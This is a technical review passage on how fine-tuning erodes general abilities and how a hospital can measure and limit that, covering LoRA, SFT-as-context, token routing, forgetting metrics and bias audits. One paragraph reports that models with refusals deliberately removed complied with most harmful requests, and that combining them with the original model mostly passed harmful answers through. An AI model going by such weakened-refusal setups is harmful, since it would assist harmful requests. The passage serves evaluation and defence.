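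### Limits on the weights

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, sums up the common view of LoRA. CapTrack and experiments by Shi and colleagues later showed the same pattern. But LoRA is not safe in itself. In the experiment with invented authors, Prashant and colleagues chose settings that taught the new facts well, and LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning. Qwen3 then lost 9.1 points on IFEval with LoRA and 9.4 with full fine-tuning. On the test of common misconceptions, it lost 16.4 points with LoRA, more than with full fine-tuning.

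Much of LoRA's apparent protection probably comes from learning less. It is still useful because the hospital can switch off the added weights for requests that don't need them.

Penalising the squared distance from the original weights worked somewhat better. It kept all of Qwen3's gain on the new facts and cut its IFEval loss to 1.9 points, but Llama 3 still lost 11.8. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones did worse than ordinary SFT, with losses of 37.8 and 50.0 points. This is hard to reconcile with CapTrack, where including a larger share of the original model in the average reduced the losses. Prashant and colleagues selected for performance on the new task, so they may have averaged in a model that had been trained too heavily.

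A more drastic way to limit the loss is to remove some of the changes after training. Li and colleagues tested a pruning method that does this, and IFEval scores stayed at their original level in all three models. However, domain accuracy in SmolLM3 and Llama barely rose above its starting level, so the pruning had removed most of what those two models had learned.

### Letting the original model write the final answer

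The remaining methods keep both the original and fine-tuned models and combine them for each request. In SFT-as-context, which Tang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, the fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the request, that answer and fixed instructions. For mathematics and coding, the instructions are to return the answer unchanged unless the model finds a specific error or a broken requirement, and to correct only that.

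Tang and colleagues tested 19 pairs of models on 11 benchmarks. They trained three of the models to estimate nutrients, and other groups had fine-tuned eight for mathematics and eight for coding. The table shows some of the averages.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Error in estimating nutrients (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
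| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| IFEval, coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Conversational questions, coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replies in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognises requests unrelated to food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The coding models recovered nearly all the 30 points they had lost on IFEval, while the combined system lost 2.1 points on programming. Generating twice does not alone explain these results. When the nutrition models revised their own answers, they still replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time. When the original models revised theirs, their average error on English meal descriptions did not improve. Their error on descriptions in other languages fell from 85.6 to 77.4, compared with 63.6 for SFT-as-context.

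Combining the models also worked better than choosing between them. One problem asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, written entirely in lower case. The original model used lower case but made an arithmetic mistake, while the fine-tuned model got the right remainder but called it $R$. Given the fine-tuned model's answer, the original model copied the working and changed the capital letters to lower case. On mathematics problems with such requirements, the original models gave a correct answer that met the requirements 21.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 15.1%. Always picking the better of their two answers would have given 27.2%, and SFT-as-context reached 30.7%.

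The method depends on the original model's skill. When formatting requirements were added to mathematics problems, the combined systems scored an average of 7.5 points lower than the original models at 7 billion parameters and 1.8 points lower at 32 billion. The smaller model often returned only the final number.

Each request now needs two generations, but the second can be short. In mathematics and coding, the second added at most 13% to the tokens generated, because the fine-tuned models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. For nutrient estimates, the second answer was about twice as long as the first. A hospital that generates 200-token summaries should expect to generate at least twice as many tokens and to keep two models available.

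Tang and colleagues explain the method with the same account of task inference as in the previous section. The fine-tuned model's answer changes which task the original model infers, but not how well it performs each task. If the answer reduces the probability of the right task by at most a share $\rho$, then the original model's error (again as a KL divergence) rises by at most

$$-\log(1 - \rho),$$

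or about 0.1 for $\rho = 0.1$. The result is only as good as its assumption that a bad first answer won't mislead the original model much.

That assumption fails for refusals. The researchers tested seven models whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. The original models complied with 17% of harmful requests, the altered models with 71%, and the two together with 62%, because the original model mostly passed on the harmful answer it received. Harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals less than deliberate removal does, but a hospital shouldn't count on SFT-as-context to restore them. It could instead show the request to the original model alone first, and stop if that model refuses.

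The experiments did not cover another risk in medicine. If the hospital fine-tuned the model to correct an outdated dose, the original model still has the old dose in its weights and might change the new dose back. The instructions to change only specific errors discourage this, but the original model could still treat the new dose as an error.

Because the method exchanges only text, the second model doesn't have to be the original. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model, had an average error of 17.4 on the nutrition task on its own and 14.1 when it saw the answers of a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B. Hospitals that chose a small model to keep patient data on their own machines could not freely use a commercial model this way.

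### Choosing a model for each token

Critical-point routing makes the choice while the answer is being written. Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, train a small network, the router, to decide at each token how much weight $\lambda_t$ to give the fine-tuned model:

$$P(x_t) = (1 - \lambda_t)\,P_{\text{original}}(x_t) + \lambda_t\,P_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t).$$

To train the router, they run both models over the fine-tuning data and mark as "critical" the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts correctly and the original does not. The router learns to recognise where these tokens occur from the original model's internal activations. During text generation, it averages its recent estimates to avoid switching back and forth between the models. The system uses only the original model when the average is below 0.35, only the fine-tuned model when it is above 0.65, and a mix of the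 two in between.

| Model and field | Domain: original | Domain: fine-tuned | Domain: routed | General: original | General: fine-tuned | General: routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 40.8 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 38.3 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, medicine | 40.1 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 54.3 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 64.4 |

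Routing scored higher than the fine-tuned model even on domain questions, probably because those also require general reasoning that fine-tuning had damaged. Routing worked less well in finance. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score on financial questions from 23.8 to 55.8 and cut its MMLU score from 54.2 to 25.3. With routing, the scores were 45.9 and 46.9, so almost a third of the domain gain was lost, along with some general ability.

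In medicine, a plain average of the two models' probabilities did nearly as well as routing. For Gemma, the average of the domain and general scores was 57.6 with plain averaging and 57.7 with routing. The main advantage of routing there was speed. With Gemma, it took 1.40 times as long as the fine-tuned model alone, while plain averaging took 1.89 times as long. Holding two models raised memory use from about 8 to 17 gigabytes. A version with a LoRA adapter needed only 9 gigabytes, because both models share the same original weights, but it scored slightly lower.

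Ki and colleagues did not use IFEval. Their general tests were multiple-choice questions, which can miss the loss of instruction following, as Shi and colleagues' results showed. When Tang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the original models and their fine-tuned nutrition models, the systems replied in the user's language only 11% to 36% of the time, compared with 66% to 96% for SFT-as-context. The fine-tuned models gave the English word "contributes" such a high probability that it had the highest average, and the rest of the reply continued in English. A router could avoid this by leaving such words to the original model, but nobody has tested whether it does.

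### How the methods compare

In the table, "Domain gain kept" is the improvement on the new task as a share of the improvement from ordinary SFT in the same study. The last column gives the change in IFEval from the starting model, first with ordinary SFT and then with the method. The table omits replay because these studies give no comparable figures for it.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Domain gain kept | Change in IFEval |
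|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | Weights, domain data | None per step | 41–55% | −9 to +3; −22 to −6 |
| FINCH | Weights, domain data | Choosing one more setting | 99–103% | −9 to +1; −22 to 0 |
| LoRA | Weights, domain data | None; saves memory | 96% | −9 to −9; −22 to −16 |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights, automatic scoring of answers | Generating answers throughout training | Similar on most tasks | About 0 on average, with no matching SFT figure |
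| RAFT | Weights, domain data, other models to merge and judge | Rewriting the data, then generating answers throughout training | 118–300% | −6 to 0; −1 to 0; −2 to −2 |
| SFT-as-context | Text access to both models | A second generation per answer | 89–95% | −19 to −2; −30 to 0 |
| Critical-point routing | Weights of both models, domain data | Training a router; 1.4 times the time per answer | 69–151% | Not measured |

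The rows come from different models and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. RAFT's 300%, for instance, reflects a gain of 6.6 points, compared with only 2.2 for ordinary SFT.

A hospital that can still retrain its model could reasonably try FINCH first, since FINCH needs no extra data or second model. If that isn't enough, the hospital could add general examples or train on the model's own answers. For a finished model, SFT-as-context has the strongest evidence on instruction following, but it needs a separate safeguard for harmful requests. None of these studies fine-tuned a model on hospital records, and most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the hospital would have to measure how much ability its own model loses.

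## Testing an adapted model against its starting model

Suppose the hospital's adapted model answers 78% of a set of medical questions correctly and rates one group's pain lower than another's. The hospital can tell what the fine-tuning changed, and whether a flaw is inherited or new, only by running the same tests on the starting model under the same conditions.

Comparing the two models' average scores isn't enough, because gains can cancel out losses. A model that forgot 90 answers and learned 70 others has the same score as one that forgot 20 and learned none, but it lost 70 more answers that its users may have relied on.

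### Counting lost and gained answers

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon and colleagues compare models question by question. Let $a_i$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Forgetting is the share of the $N$ questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and backward transfer is the share that went the other way:

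$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^{\text{pre}} \left(1 - a_i^{\text{post}}\right), \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - a_i^{\text{pre}}\right) a_i^{\text{post}}.$$

On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are only luck. A model that guesses among $k$ options makes one lucky guess for every $k - 1$ wrong ones, so if its accuracy is $\bar{a}$, lucky guesses make up $(1 - \bar{a})/(k - 1)$ of its answers. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the share of wrong answers after training to estimate how much of the forgetting is chance:

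$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - \bar{a}^{\text{pre}}}{k - 1} \left(1 - \bar{a}^{\text{post}}\right).$$

The estimate for backward transfer works out to the same number. They subtract it from both measures and treat any negative result as zero.

Suppose the hospital asks 1,000 questions with four options each. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, with 90 answers lost and 70 gained. The chance share is $(0.20/3) \times 0.22$, or about 1.5%, so corrected forgetting is about 7.5% and corrected backward transfer about 5.5%. By the same reasoning about guesses, the starting model truly knew 73.3% of the answers, so it lost about a tenth of what it knew. (The paper's own example, a fall from 80% to 70%, gives 8% by this formula, although the text has "about 6%".)

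The method assumes that when a model has to guess, it is equally likely to pick any option, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Even if both assumptions hold, the correction is probably too small, because it uses the error rate on all questions after training, which is 22% here. A model that had to guess at a question before training will usually have to guess again, and will then be wrong 75% of the time. If so, luck explains about 5 points of both the losses and the gains, leaving 4% forgotten and 2% learned. The hospital can check this by running the starting model twice, with the options in a different order each time, and counting how many answers change.

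The counts also help show whether the drop in accuracy is real. If training had no overall effect, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 would then occur about 13% of the time, so a two-point drop on 1,000 questions is weak evidence of a decline. This is McNemar's test, which also works for bias.

### Results for coding and mathematics models

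Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to Qwen2.5 base models that their developers had further pretrained on code or mathematics. The table shows corrected averages over public multiple-choice tests in subjects from common sense to science. The last column gives the loss divided by the share of questions the base model answered correctly other than by chance.

| Model | Lost | Gained | Loss relative to what it knew |
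|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 6.8% | 5.1% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4% | 5.1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% | 21% |

They conclude that larger models forget less, but among the coding models this is consistently true only when forgetting is measured relative to the model's original knowledge. The mathematics model lost the most in the liberal arts, where it forgot 20.0% and gained 1.6%. Even on the mathematics questions in these tests, it lost 7.5% and gained 4.3%.

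Comparing only average scores would have hidden much of this. For example, the 7-billion-parameter coding model lost 9.0% and gained 13.8% on common-sense questions, which would have appeared only as an improvement.

Some of the measured forgetting is a failure to answer in the required way. Prompts for the base and coding models normally included worked examples. When the researchers removed the examples and used a chat format, the coding models seemed to forget much more. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the US might respond and then continue with program code, which made its answer hard to identify.

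The same problem affected models fine-tuned from an assistant. Nemotron Code Reasoning, trained from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models to reason about code, lost 17.7% at 7 billion parameters and 14.9% at 14 billion. It sometimes put its answer inside Python code, or gave a number when the question asked for an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the prompt failed to bring out. The hospital should therefore read a sample of the lost answers and repeat those questions with worked examples.

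### Changing only the patient's group

To test for bias, researchers can change one detail about a patient, such as sex or ethnicity, and check whether the model's answer changes. This is called a counterfactual audit, and the share of answers that change is the flip rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from those given without a description. MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate, at 16.0%, and OpenBioLLM had the highest.

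Bias can't fully explain these rates, because the added description gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the case was about a newborn. A model may also change its answer when asked the same question again.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's decisions change when it is given the same input again. They ran six models on 16 invented patient cases, repeating each case ten times for most models. Their main model made different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across the six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor developer explained the differences.

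This rate is the baseline, or noise floor, for any flip rate. Young and Matthews (2026) used this baseline in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* to test 17 models in 24 configurations. They described the same patients in pain as men or women of four races. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer more often than asking again did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. None of their 1,386 comparisons with White men remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

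The hospital should measure this baseline for both of its models and subtract it from each flip rate. But a small remainder doesn't prove that a model is fair. Suppose it chooses "urgent" with probability $p_0$ when a child's family speaks English and $p_1$ when the family needs an interpreter. As Bellibatlu and colleagues show, the expected flip rate between the two versions is

$$\frac{2p_0(1 - p_0) + 2p_1(1 - p_1)}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2.$$

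The fraction is the noise floor averaged over the two versions, and only the squared difference comes from bias. If $p_0$ is 50% and $p_1$ is 60%, the noise floor is 49% and the flip rate is 50%, so a ten-point bias adds only one point to it.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In this example, one would expect 30% of the cases to be urgent only with the interpreter and 20% to be urgent only without. With 300 cases, those shares are 90 and 60 cases, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The difference between the shares also equals the full ten-point bias. This approach can miss opposite biases in different cases because they can cancel out. To find them, the hospital has to run each version of a case several times.

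The effect of the adaptation is then the change in this gap:

$$(p_1 - p_0)_{\text{adapted}} - (p_1 - p_0)_{\text{starting}}.$$

In Aljohani and colleagues' triage study, fine-tuning closed a 12.3-point gap between families who needed an interpreter and English-speaking families. Flip rates alone would be unreliable here because fine-tuning had also made the model more stable.

### Seeds, names and cases

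A seed sets the random numbers a program uses. It affects which words a model picks when generating text, so the hospital should test each case with several seeds and treat the seed the same way throughout. Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs when only the seed changed, 5.7% when only the patient's stated identity changed, and 19.3% when both changed. The 19.3% should be compared with the 17.9%, since the seed changes in both.

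Generating text without random sampling (at "temperature 0") can reduce the noise. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, it removed all disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but outputs from a model on a commercial server still contradicted each other in 2.3% of comparisons. A hospital that plans to use random sampling with patients should also test the model with random sampling.

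Training also depends on a random seed, so repeating it can produce a different model. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of several tasks. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy stayed close to 85%, yet two runs typically gave different answers to 5% of the questions. On a small set of questions about causes and effects, they differed on 32%. A larger model may vary less, but the hospital should ideally repeat its training at least three times before attributing a change to its notes. Bias can also vary between runs, as status quo bias did in the cross-tuning experiment.

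The choice of names can also create a false result. When Young and Matthews indicated race and sex only by name, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the result could have looked like a bias against them.

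Their study also shows why the number of cases matters. With six cases, the lowest p-value their test can give is 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. Running the same six cases more times would not lower that minimum. The cases must also require the model to make its own judgment. In a pilot that included the patient's own pain rating, the models copied that rating in 61% to 100% of their responses, so the pilot could hardly have revealed a bias.

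Finally, both models need the same technical setup. Young and Matthews ran a compressed version of the Gemma weights on their own computer and a more precise version of the same weights on a commercial service. The commercial version recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, though the software and prompt format also differed. If the hospital compared a compressed adapted model with an uncompressed starting model, it could wrongly attribute such a difference to its training data.

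### Comparing the models' internal activations

The tests described so far examine only what the models write. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) look for changes in bias inside the model. They represent each sentence by its hidden state, the vector of activations in the model's last layer, averaged over the sentence's tokens.

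Fine-tuning can reshape the space in which these vectors lie, so the researchers don't compare them directly. They describe each sentence $x$ by how similar its vector $e(x)$ is to those of 1,000 fixed neutral sentences, called anchors:

$$r(x) = \left[\cos(e(x), e(a_1)), \dots, \cos(e(x), e(a_m))\right].$$

This is like describing a town's position by its distances to known landmarks, which works even if two maps use different coordinates. They then measure how far sentences about a group lie from positive statements, such as "This person is trustworthy", and from negative ones:

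$$B = (\text{average distance to negative}) - (\text{average distance to positive}).$$

The bias shift is $\Delta B = B_{\text{adapted}} - B_{\text{starting}}$. A negative value means that the group has moved towards the negative statements.

To test the measure, they fine-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on harmful or harmless answers and blended the resulting models in different proportions. $\Delta B$ correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 settings, and the strongest correlation was −0.84. The measure was less reliable with LoRA, especially for Gemma, where two of the three correlations were close to zero. Calculating $\Delta B$ takes about three minutes per model, while the benchmarks of biased output took from 9 minutes to over two and a half hours.

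The measure is better at detecting a change than at showing its size. When the researchers trained 21 Llama models on data with different shares of harmful answers, $\Delta B$ jumped between 0% and 10% harmful data instead of rising gradually. It doesn't reliably identify which group is affected, and part of the shift may reflect a change in how often the model refuses. Nobody has tested it on harmless domain training like the hospital's. It also can't detect a bias inherited from the starting model, because $\Delta B$ is zero when both models associate a group with negative traits equally strongly.

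Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, address a different question, namely what a model was fine-tuned on. This is useful if the hospital downloads a medical model whose developer has not published the training data. It is the work mentioned earlier in which adding an activation difference made a model write text like its fine-tuning data. The researchers run both models on 10,000 random web texts and average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

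$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{starting}}\right).$$

They can also convert this difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. The researchers gave such results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out the training objective of 33 fine-tuned models. With five test questions per model, the agent identified the general objective for 91% of the models, but it got most of the details right for only 30%. An agent that could only question the models identified the general objective for 39%, even with 50 questions per model.

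The traces seem to come from overfitting to what the training examples have in common. They were weaker in models adapted to a broader domain and almost absent after general chat training. Adding one general text for every ten training documents reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. A lack of traces therefore doesn't prove that the fine-tuning was harmless. Like $\Delta B$, the method also can't detect whatever the two models share.

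### A test sequence for the hospital

1. Before training, prepare a fixed set of tests. It should cover CapTrack's three groups of measures (what the model can do, what it does by default and how it carries out instructions), as well as harmful requests and patient cases that differ only in the patient's group. Use several names per group and dozens of different cases.
2. Run the starting model on everything at least twice, with the software, prompts and settings that staff will use. The differences between the runs are the noise floor.
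3. Train the adapted model with at least three seeds if the budget allows, and run the same tests on each version. If there are many checkpoints to screen, $\Delta B$ is a cheap way to decide which to examine first.
4. List the lost and gained answers by subject. Read a sample of the lost ones and repeat them with a reworded prompt or worked examples, to see whether the model has lost the knowledge or only the required format.
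5. Compare the gap between patient groups in the two models, including its direction, to see whether it is inherited, amplified or new. If the starting model shows no gap, test its base model too.
6. Repeat the tests after every repair. When Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the result often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer.
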